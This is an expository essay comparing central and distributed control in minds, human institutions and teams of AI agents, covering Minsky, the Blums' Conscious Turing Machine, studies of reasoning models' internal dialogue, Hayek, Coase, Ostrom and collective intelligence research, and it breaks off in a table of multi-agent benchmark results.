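Other problems, such as going round in circles, can affect any method. Minsky proposed handling these with a second brain that watches the first. In *B-Brains*, he describes an A-brain connected to the outside world and a B-brain connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain can stop the A-brain if it keeps repeating itself, or push it towards a broader view if it gets lost in detail.

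The B-brain can do this without representing what the A-brain is working on, just as a management consultant can notice that a client's meetings never reach a decision without being able to do the client's job. This partly answers the homunculus problem, because the inner supervisor needs much less intelligence than the system it supervises. But the B-brain can misjudge what it sees. Adding a long column of numbers looks like a pointless loop from the outside, so the B-brain might interrupt it. Minsky suggests that people who are used to variety might experience such interruptions as boredom. He also warns that an A-brain and a B-brain that watched each other too closely could become unstable.

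### A society with managers

Minsky's society is strongly hierarchical. In *Hierarchies*, he compares the agent Builder to a senior executive because it does no physical work. It only activates other agents, which activate others, until some agents move the fingers. He considers a hierarchy like this the easiest way to start on most problems, since each agent has only one supervisor and a few subordinates.

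But a tree fails when two agents need each other. In *Heterarchies*, Minsky imagines that the agency See has to determine whether a scene contains two blocks or three. See could find out by having Move push the front block aside, but Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each is working for the other, so neither can be the boss. The arrangement also requires memory, because See has to interrupt its first job to do the second and then resume where it left off.

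As a mind grows, it acquires more managers. According to what Minsky called Papert's principle, some of the most important steps in mental growth come from finding new ways to manage existing skills, not only from acquiring new ones. A child who can count, measure and compare still has to learn which of these to use when they give different answers.

Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, a page of definitions from the book, gives Minsky's principle of noncompromise, which is that the longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. Suppose a child's agency for play contains one agent for building towers and another for knocking them down. If neither prevails, the agency loses strength, and hunger may take over, so that the child goes to the kitchen. The managers do not settle conflicts by averaging, whereas Dulberg's simulated agent added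 up the scores of its competing needs. Adding scores makes sense when one action can partly satisfy several needs, but noncompromise makes more sense when half of each plan would be useless, as with half a tower.

Each agency in the society can also have its own goals. Minsky thought that people learn many of their goals from parents and others they are attached to. Praise from such a person teaches a child how to do something and also makes the child want to do it more often.

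In the 2005 draft, Minsky arranges a mind's processes into six levels, from instinctive reactions to reflection on one's own ideals. An imaginary critic asks which level is in charge. Minsky replies that such a complex system would flail about without ways of managing itself, but that putting all control in one place would be unwise because a single mistake could then ruin everything. He wants many ways of managing a mind, each with limited powers, which is a much more moderate position than the word "society" suggests.

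The theory's main weakness is that nobody has built such a mind. Minsky wrote in the glossary that his theories had not been simulated, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough. Seventeen years after the book came out, Singh reported few attempts to implement much of it. The blocks robot is good evidence that a machine may need many methods to see, but it provides little evidence about whether thousands of agents could organise themselves well enough to hold a conversation or run a business.

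### The global workspace

Minsky's agents mostly affect their neighbours, which makes it hard to see how a mind could apply everything it has learned to one unfamiliar problem. The neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed a solution, the global workspace, a shared channel that broadcasts one item at a time to all of a mind's specialised processes. He compared it to a theatre in which a few actors perform on a lit stage before a huge audience in the dark. The audience members are the specialised processes, and they compete to get their own information onto the stage. In Baars's theory of consciousness, the contents of consciousness are whatever is on the stage.

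*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) gives an everyday example of how a mind can retrieve a name without any part of it needing information in advance about where the name is stored. Someone meets an acquaintance at a party and cannot remember her name. The question reaches the stage, and every process receives it. One process contributes the information that they met in a neuroscience class. This is broadcast too, and it prompts another process to recall her interest in consciousness. A third wrongly suggests that the name begins with S. An hour later, on the drive home, the name Tina comes to mind.

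A workspace therefore sends information to every process. This is wasteful compared with a telephone exchange, which connects one caller to one other, but it works even when the system has no record of which process can supply the answer. Unlike Minsky's agencies, though, the processes must share a format for what they broadcast.

### A machine without an executive

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum turned the theatre into a formal design called the Conscious Turing Machine. They believe it would be conscious, but that question is separate from how it controls itself. The stage is a small buffer that holds one item and does no processing. The audience is about 17 million processors (2²⁴), a number chosen to be roughly consistent with the human cortex. The processors communicate in an internal language that the machine develops for itself.

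At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor submits a chunk containing its address, the time, a short piece of information and a number for the information's importance. The number is positive for good news and negative for bad, and its size works as a bid. The chunks compete in pairs, and each winner moves up a level. After 24 rounds, one chunk reaches the stage, and the machine broadcasts it to every processor.

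Other workspace models include a central executive, but the Blums deliberately leave it out. They argue that an executive would have to know which processors had the expertise, time and inclination to solve each new problem, and that Baars does not explain how it could know this. In their machine, a processor with a problem bids high to have it broadcast, and any processor that can help may then bid in turn. They predict that neither consciousness nor general intelligence requires a central executive.

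This argument shows that an executive needs information about which parts of the system can help with a problem, but it doesn't rule out an executive that has a way to get it. The routers in mixture-of-experts models, for instance, learn from experience which subnetworks to use. An executive could also broadcast a request and choose among the replies. The Blums' case is strongest for problems so new that past experience doesn't indicate which parts can help. Even there it remains a prediction, since they present the machine as a simple formal model, not a working general intelligence.

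### A tournament with four bidders

In an ordinary knockout tournament, a player's chances depend on the draw. A machine whose processors cannot change places needs a fairer contest, which the Blums achieve with two rules. First, if two chunks bid *a* and *b*, the chunk that bid *a* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Second, the winner enters the next round with a bid of *a* + *b*.

Suppose four processors bid 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bidders of 1 and 2 meet in the first round. The chunk with the bid of 1 wins a third of the time and then carries a bid of 3. The winner of the other match carries 7. The first chunk therefore wins the final with probability 3/10, and its overall chance is 1/3 × 3/10, or 10 per cent. There are only three ways to pair four bidders, and all of them give the same results:

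| Bid | 1 meets 2, 3 meets 4 | 1 meets 3, 2 meets 4 | 1 meets 4, 2 meets 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 × 3/10 = 10% | 1/4 × 4/10 = 10% | 1/5 × 5/10 = 10% |
| 2 | 2/3 × 3/10 = 20% | 2/6 × 6/10 = 20% | 2/5 × 5/10 = 20% |
| 3 | 3/7 × 7/10 = 30% | 3/4 × 4/10 = 30% | 3/5 × 5/10 = 30% |
| 4 | 4/7 × 7/10 = 40% | 4/6 × 6/10 = 40% | 4/5 × 5/10 = 40% |

The sum of the first pair's bids appears once in a denominator and once in a numerator, so it cancels out and leaves the processor's own bid divided by the total. The same cancellation happens at every level of a larger tree, so the Blums can prove the result for any number of rounds. Without the second rule, winners would keep their original bids, and a processor's chance of winning would depend on its position. The processor that bid 4 would win about 41 per cent of the time if its first opponent bid 3, but about 49 per cent if its first opponent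 bid 1.

The weighted coin tosses also let processors with similar bids share the machine's attention. If two processors bid 1,024 and 1,025, each gets about half. If the highest bid always won, the lower bidder would get none for as long as the bids stayed the same.

### Who sets the bids?

The tournament treats bids fairly, but the bids themselves may be too high or too low. Each processor sets its own bids, and its built-in learning algorithm adjusts them afterwards. In the example of the forgotten name, the processor that suggested S would learn to bid lower, and the one that found Tina would learn to bid higher. This gives the machine a decentralised way to check results, as long as it eventually finds out which processor was right. If feedback is late or absent, a processor that bids high but is mistaken could keep winning.

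Processors can also raise their bids in an emergency. Every broadcast includes the total of all bids in its tournament. The Blums suggest that a processor with an urgent problem can bid this total, which gives it at least an even chance of winning if the others bid as before. In the example above, where the total was 10, a processor that raises its bid from 1 to 10 increases its chance from 10 to about 53 per cent. But if all four bid 10, each has a 25 per cent chance, and the bids no longer show which problems are urgent. The system depends on processors that learn to bid honestly, or at least on a learning rule that punishes exaggeration.

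The designer keeps some central influence as well. One fixed number for the whole machine, its "disposition", determines whether good or bad news has the advantage. A chunk's strength in the tournament is the absolute value of its bid plus the disposition times the signed bid. Suppose the bids are now +1, +2, +3 and −4, where the −4 is a warning. With a disposition of 0, the warning wins 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the four strengths are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 2, so the warning's chance drops to 18 per cent, and at 1 it can't win at all. The disposition does not choose any particular item, but a bad setting could keep every warning off the stage. The designer also builds in the machine's basic needs, through processors that monitor quantities such as fuel and temperature, much as the hypothalamus does for an animal.

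### Is the stage a bottleneck?

Everything broadcast to the whole machine has to pass through one buffer that holds a single item. At ten ticks a second, if all 17 million processors made equal bids, each would wait about 19 days on average for its turn. A chunk also takes 2.4 seconds to climb the tree, though comparing eight chunks at a time would cut this to 0.8 seconds.

The Blums relieve the bottleneck with direct links. When two processors have their chunks broadcast one after the other, a link forms between them, and they can then communicate without the stage. In their example of learning to ride a bicycle, most of the communication goes through the stage at first and moves to the links with practice. The stage matters again only when something unexpected gets in the way. In people, too, practice weakened the connection between the higher-order thalamus and the frontoparietal network.

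A bottleneck is not necessarily a controller. The stage is as central as anything could be by the test of convergence, and its failure would do serious damage, since only existing links would still work. But it makes no decisions of its own that could override others. Whichever processor has just won holds power for a moment. If its broadcast carries a strong enough negative value, every processor has to spend as much time as it can on making that value less negative, even if it neglects some of its essential duties. The winning processor is then something like a commander, but a different one may take its place a tenth of a second later.

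Broadcasting suits a search for scattered information, such as a name, but is less obviously suited to a project that lasts for months. The machine would have to keep the project's goal in many processors' memories and bring it back to the stage whenever other matters displaced it.

### Conversations inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models are language models that have learned, through rewards for correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason better because their chains of thought work like a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise. They call this a "society of thought" and cite Minsky as a forerunner.

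In the study, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, responded to 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. So did ordinary instruction-tuned models, including their closest counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each response: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

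The differences were large, even after adjusting for the problem and the length of the response. Questions and answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's responses than in DeepSeek-V3's, shifts of perspective were 21 points more common, and reconciliation was 19 points more common. For the same three behaviours, the gaps between QwQ-32B and its relative were 46, 38 and 34 points, and conflict was 29 points more common in QwQ-32B's responses. Model size did not explain the differences, since instruction-tuned models with 8 billion and 671 billion parameters showed little of this behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of it on harder problems.

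In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included repeated objections to its own assumptions, while DeepSeek-V3's led directly to a wrong answer. Gemini identified five perspectives in one of DeepSeek-R1's chemistry responses, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. Across all the problems, the perspectives in reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and emotional stability than those in ordinary models, but less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues note that research has found a similar pattern in human teams that perform well.

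### Turning the conversation up and down

Counting behaviours cannot show that they help, so the researchers also manipulated them. They took a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and separated its internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and is active mostly in conversations. They then raised or lowered its activity while the model wrote.

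The test was Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. On 1,024 such problems, the model normally scored 27.1 per cent. Strengthening the feature raised this to 54.8 per cent and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Strengthening other conversational features, chosen at random, also helped, but only by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening features unrelated to conversation.

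When Kim and colleagues suppressed the surprise feature, accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent, although all four behaviours became rarer. If the model's normal reasoning depended heavily on inner conversation, accuracy would probably have fallen further. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per response. Checking helps in Countdown because a player can test any attempt at once and try again. A word like "Oh!" might help by interrupting a bad attempt, whether or not a second perspective takes over. In their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed less than a quarter of the effect to checking and similar strategies, but they could only account for the strategies they had measured.

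In their last set of experiments, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown for 250 steps. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a small extent, for the right format, but never for conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts became more frequent during training, while reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, the responses contained two recognisable personas that referred to themselves as "we".

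They also gave some models a head start by first training them on solved problems written as dialogues. Other models saw solutions to the same problems written as monologues. All then had the same training with rewards:

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | about 18% |

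Models trained on Countdown dialogues also improved faster than models without that training on a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones. But the ordinary Qwen model eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues sped up learning without raising the limit of what it could learn. These models are also very small, and it is uncertain whether a much larger one would need such help.

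### One network writes every voice

The most serious difficulty is telling a conversation from one writer's second thoughts. The instructions for spotting a conflict of perspectives gave "Wait, that can't be right" as an example, but a person working alone might also write that after noticing an arithmetic mistake. The comparison between dialogues and monologues has a similar problem. A dialogue naturally contains doubts, false starts and corrections, whereas Kim and colleagues' example of a monologue moves steadily from the premises to the solution. A fairer test would use monologues with just as many doubts and corrections. If dialogues still led to faster learning, the social form itself would explain the difference.

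The findings also depend on the judgement of a language model, Gemini, which agreed fairly well with a human rater and better with another language model. To test whether Gemini could identify speakers, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test does not show how often Gemini would find several voices in one person's private notes.

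Even a perfect judge would not settle whether the voices are separate parts. In *Overlapping Minds*, Minsky raised a similar problem with the popular idea that everyone has a left-brain mind and a right-brain mind. By the same reasoning, he wrote, everyone also has a front-brain mind and a back-brain mind. He thought part of a structure should count as a thing in its own right only if the relationships within it had some significant coherence. The perspectives in a chain of thought may keep a consistent tone for a few sentences, but it would be stronger evidence of separate parts if one could fail while the others kept working. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the models simulate a group or a single mind simulating a group.

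A chain of thought is in some ways closer to the Blums' stage than to Minsky's society. It is a single channel that carries one piece of text at a time, and everything written so far can influence what comes next. But no independent processors compete for the channel, since the same network writes the proposal, the objection and the verdict. The society of thought is therefore better evidence that checking and disagreement are useful than that a mind can do without central control. Relying on one network also limits what disagreement can achieve, because a second voice can correct the first one's arithmetic but cannot supply a fact that the network never learned and that isn't in the text.

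## Whether human societies are a good model for general intelligence

People can help each other in ways that the voices in one model's chain of thought cannot, because different people have learned different things. A village doctor may know the patient and a chemist abroad may know the drug, and the patient benefits from both even if the two never meet. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take this kind of cooperation as the model for AI in general. They reject the idea that AI will culminate in one enormous mind that keeps improving itself until it leaves humanity far behind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

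1. Human intelligence is already a property of groups more than of individuals.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any of their members could.
3. AI continues this sequence, because language models learn from the written record of human social life, and reasoning models start to argue with themselves when trainers reward only correct answers.
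4. The next leap will therefore come from societies of people and AI agents.
5. Builders should put as much effort into the institutions that agents work in as into the agents themselves.

Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and in that respect the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

The second premise is only partly true. The human brain roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and Evans and colleagues cite research linking larger primate groups to a larger neocortex, so minds and societies seem to have grown together. Chimpanzees raised in human families have never learned to hold a conversation, however much talk they heard. The third premise relies on the "society of thought" study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. They now write that the conversational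 structure causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems, but suppressing it in that study reduced accuracy only slightly.

Even if all three premises were true, the fourth step would not follow. Evolution could not enlarge the brain freely, because large brains need a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. Cooperation may have been easier than enlarging the brain further. Engineers face different constraints, because they can add more chips to a single system. Whatever the next leap turns out to be, the fifth step is easier to accept, since companies already use large numbers of agents.

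### Roles and institutions

Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which would rely more on defined roles, as a court does. A trial can go ahead with any qualified judge because everyone in the room understands what a judge may do. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

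But a court depends on its judges. Governments train them, pay them and remove corrupt ones, and the role would be worth little if nobody competent and honest filled it. Roles for AI agents would likewise supplement the work of aligning each model but could not replace it.

The proposal also allows a good deal of hierarchy. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, creates a small society of copies to work on it and then recombines their results. One of the copies might create a subordinate society. Each agent that creates a society is its orchestrator while the problem lasts.

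### Prices and scattered knowledge

Most human cooperation takes place between strangers who never agreed on a plan. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy's main problem is how to use knowledge that no one person has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is half-empty or which machine is idle. Statistics leave this out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but thought that decisions about local circumstances should stay with the people who know them.

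His example was tin, whose users cut back when the price rises, even if they have no idea why it has risen. Suppose three factories use 100 tonnes a month between them, and the supply falls to 70. Each factory knows what it would cost to replace a tonne of tin with something else:

| Factory | Tin used before | Cost of replacing a tonne | Cut after a price rise | Cut if a planner takes 30% from each |
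|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | 50 tonnes | £20 | 30 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Toy maker | 20 tonnes | £40 | 0 | 6 tonnes |
| Solder maker | 30 tonnes | £90 | 0 | 9 tonnes |
| Total cost of replacement | | | £600 | £1,350 |

When the price rises by £20 a tonne, the cannery buys less, while the other two factories pay the extra. This adjustment costs less than half as much as the planner's equal cuts, though no factory's managers have learned anything about the other factories.

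A planner who knew all three replacement costs could order the same cuts, and Hayek conceded that one mind with all the information could in principle match the market. But each factory would have a reason to exaggerate its need for tin to the planner, and the figures would change as soon as the cannery found a cheaper substitute. In a market, a factory that exaggerates its need has to pay for tin it could have replaced. But prices are biased toward richer buyers because they measure what buyers are willing and able to pay. A poor hospital can lose a scarce material to a rich toy maker.

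### Why firms have bosses

People in a firm change departments because a manager tells them to, not because a price has changed. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why firms, which it calls "islands of conscious power" (another economist's phrase), exist in a market economy. Coase answered that markets cost something to use. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they often cannot specify in advance what they will need. An employment contract replaces many separate deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits and the employer fills in the details later.

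Suppose a café has 100 small jobs a month, and arranging each one with an outside worker takes £5 worth of the owner's time, or £500 in total. If managing an employee costs £200 a month, hiring one is cheaper. With only 20 jobs, the outside workers would be cheaper. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

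Coase's theory implies that the right amount of central control depends on how hard it is to reach agreements compared with giving orders. Software agents can exchange offers in milliseconds, which favours the market. But they still have trouble specifying a vague task in advance, which was one of the main reasons Coase gave for having a boss. He also pointed out that people can return to the open market if a firm organises production badly. A controller built into a single mind has no such competition unless its designers compare it with alternatives.

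### Rules without an owner

Markets and firms work less well for things that many people share, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found many groups of users who kept such resources from ruin without a government or a private owner in charge, which economists had often assumed they could not do. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers they compared, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation. In the arrangements that lasted, users could usually help change the rules, the monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties began small and increased for repeat offenders.

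Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also studied such problems in the laboratory. Eight players could each put tokens into a shared resource, which paid less per token as the total increased. The group would have earned most by putting in 36 tokens. According to game theory, selfish players would put in 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. Players who could talk face to face often agreed to put in less and kept their promises, although nobody enforced them. Players who could fine each other but not talk wasted much of their gain on fines. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, with about 90 per cent of the maximum earnings.

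Such communities have no commander, but they put a lot of work into checking. Their members can also see what is at stake, since overfishing harms the people who make the rules. A team of AI agents would need a similar reason to care about a shared resource, such as their computing budget.

### Dividing a problem

In all these arrangements, most people don't have to take part in most decisions. Simon called the general pattern near-decomposability, meaning that the parts of a system interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. He compared it to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. If temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, while differences between rooms shrink by 1 per cent, then after ten hours the differences within rooms have fallen to about a thousandth of their original size, but about 90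 per cent of the differences between rooms remain. One thermometer per room is then enough to measure temperatures throughout the building. Similarly, a head office can work from summaries, provided each department has settled its internal affairs first.

Some problems do not divide this way. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If every dial clicks at its correct setting, ten people can take one dial each and need about 50 tries apiece. Without the clicks, they have to search for the whole combination, which takes about five billion billion tries each. Adding workers helps much only if they can recognise partial success.

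Near-decomposability does not favour societies over brains, because brain areas are also more densely connected internally than to each other. Both benefit from stable intermediate units, though by less than Simon's story of the two watchmakers suggested. Simon calculated that Hora, who builds watches from stable subassemblies, would be about 4,000 times as fast as his rival. Teaching notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the correct ratio is about 2,000. Simon counted about five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and take the full ten parts.

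### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In its first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played draughts against a computer. One statistical factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor only 18 per cent. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the groups' scores on the main factor correlated with their draughts results at 0.52. The average intelligence of the members correlated with those results at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

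A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. It ended with an architectural design task. When 63 people did this task alone, the more intelligent ones did better, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did on it.

Groups scored higher on the collective factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if they took turns speaking more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the emotion-reading test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no significant difference. The turn-taking result appeals to opponents of central control, since groups did worse when a few people dominated the conversation.

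Other researchers have had trouble repeating these findings. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples, the factor's correlation with performance on a separate task was 0.26, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation (0.26 squared), compared with 27 per cent for draughts in the original study. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

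Woolley and colleagues responded with more data. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way a group collaborated predicted its score better than its members' skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, objected that this pool left out published studies that used other tests. In their own sample of 29 groups, two factors fitted better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and favour a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

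The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of people problems with a single correct answer. Individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence. Sensitivity to other people's emotions still helped, but taking turns evenly did not. A team that solves equations should therefore start with capable members, but how members work together may matter more in a negotiation, which has no single correct answer.

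A general factor would show that groups that are better at one task tend to be better at others, but not that any group can do most kinds of intellectual work, which is the sense of general intelligence that matters for AGI. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the main factor explained 41 per cent of the variation among groups that communicated only by text, compared with 49 per cent for groups that met in person. This result does carry over to software agents, which mostly exchange text.

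### Flat and tall teams in science

Scientific research is closer to the work people hope an AGI will do. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) analyzed 89,575 reports by scientists of what they had done for a paper. They separated leading roles, such as directing the research, from supporting ones, such as collecting data, and calculated each team's share of leaders. A team of ten with five leaders has a ratio of 0.5 and is fairly flat, while one with a single leader has a ratio of 0.1 and is tall. They also used the reports to estimate this ratio for about 16.4 million other papers.

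Xu and colleagues found that tall, hierarchical teams produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. They also raised the productivity of the people at the top and lowered it for those below. The researchers did not assign scientists to teams, so the type of project could explain some of these differences. A laboratory that wants to measure a known quantity more precisely may need many people to follow one procedure, and it would publish less novel work under any structure. The finding also fits a division of labour in which loosely organised teams look for new ideas and more hierarchical ones develop them. In either case, universities and journals did some of the checking for these teams.

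### A society compared with a brain

The most obvious difference between a society and a brain is how much information their parts can exchange. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second, with similar rates in 17 languages. The corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, has roughly 200 million fibres, according to a 1992 count by Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues. If each fibre carried only one bit per second, the corpus callosum would carry about five million times as much information as speech. The true ratio is uncertain, because many fibres may carry overlapping signals and a short sentence can draw on a lot of shared knowledge. Communication between people is further limited because, as Simon noted, a person can hold only one conversation at a time.

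Still, a wide channel is only one of the things that unite a brain. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some people with severe epilepsy. In laboratory tests, these patients' two hemispheres can respond to different information, but in daily life the patients mostly act as one person. Their hemispheres still share a body and many connections deeper in the brain.

Brain cells also share interests more fully than people ever do, because they have almost the same genes and die together. Hunger and thirst may compete for control of behaviour, but both help keep the animal alive. People can profit at the expense of their group, so societies spend heavily on contracts, audits and police. A design copied from human institutions would include protections against cheating that a single mind might not need.

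Unlike neurons, which cannot leave the brain, most people can move between groups, although few could live entirely alone for long. An employee, for example, can resign and work elsewhere. A society can therefore replace a bad judge or let a bad firm fail while the people involved carry on. This flexibility requires duplication, because each member of a society needs a complete mind.

Societies are also slower to act as a unit. A driver can see a child run into the road and brake within a second or two, but a committee would need longer to agree on what it had seen. This is partly why crews and armies put one person in command. Simon suggested that larger units generally work on slower timescales, with senior executives planning further ahead than the people below them. The slowness matters less when members can act separately, as when a million shoppers respond to a shortage on the same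 afternoon without having to agree first.

### Can a group have one set of beliefs?

A person who asks an AGI for advice will expect consistent answers. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied when a group can give consistent answers. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages, which the law requires if there was a valid contract and the defendant did what it forbade.

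| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, gives them equal weight and settles each question by the same rule, using only their answers to that question.

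Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. The court could vote only on the two legal conditions and derive the verdict from the results. The defendant would then pay, even though two of the three judges disagree with that verdict. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group organised in this kind of way can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that need not match those of its members. A company can be such an agent, but a market is not one, because the judgements of its buyers and sellers do not have to be consistent.

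The procedure that keeps a group consistent has to determine which judgements give way to which. That is a central function, even if a written rule performs it instead of a commander. Brains have the problem too, since people hold contradictory beliefs and act against their stated goals. But a person who notices a contradiction can at least try to resolve it without consulting others.

### Members that can be copied

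Copying removes some of these differences for AI agents. A model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 160 billion bits. A connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in 16 seconds. Conveying that many bits through speech, at 39 bits per second, would take about 130 years. The copy includes everything the model learned in training, so while a human expert has to teach each apprentice separately, a developer can start a thousand equally skilled copies at once and delete them when the job is finished.

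Conflicts of interest also shrink, because identical copies begin with the same trained preferences. But two copies can still be instructed to take opposite sides, as when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller, and agents from different companies may have owners whose interests conflict. In the mixed societies that Evans and colleagues expect, the human members would still speak slowly and have interests of their own.

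Hayek's problem also remains, because copies no longer know the same things once they have read different material. Suppose a thousand agents each study 500 pages and send an orchestrator a one-page summary. The orchestrator then reads a thousand pages instead of half a million, but one agent may leave out a seemingly unimportant detail that another needs. The agents could instead search each other's notes directly, which would preserve more detail and leave the orchestrator with less information to route.

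Copying also weakens one of the main advantages of a society, which is that its members can correct each other's mistakes. If three people each have an 80 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 89.6 per cent of the time, but three copies that make the same mistakes are right only 80 per cent of the time. Giving the copies different instructions or sources can make their errors less alike, but every copy will still have any false belief that came from training. A developer who wants a system that corrects itself as a society does may have to use members that differ, and lose some of the convenience of identical ones.

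## Whether teams of AI agents do better with a coordinator

Researchers can test a coordinator's effect more directly in AI agents than in brains or societies, because they can give the same model the same task and change only how the agents work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Teams with a coordinator did almost twice as well as a single agent at financial research, but half as well at step-by-step planning.

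### Five ways to organise the work

Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In an orchestrated team, an orchestrator checks the results, and the other agents exchange messages only with it. In a peer team, the agents debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message each other directly.

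The researchers used six benchmarks, or sets of test tasks: financial research, web browsing, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine models before the researchers could run it on the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

Every design had the same instructions and tools, and an average budget of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. An orchestrated team took about 28 turns on a task, compared with 7 for a single agent, so each turn could be only about a quarter as long. Matching the budgets makes a fairer test than giving a team of four agents four times the resources. But the budgets may not have been fully matched, because by another of the paper's measures, orchestrated teams had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, despite nearly equal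 success rates.

### Where teams gained and lost

These are the average success rates on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Peer team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
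| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

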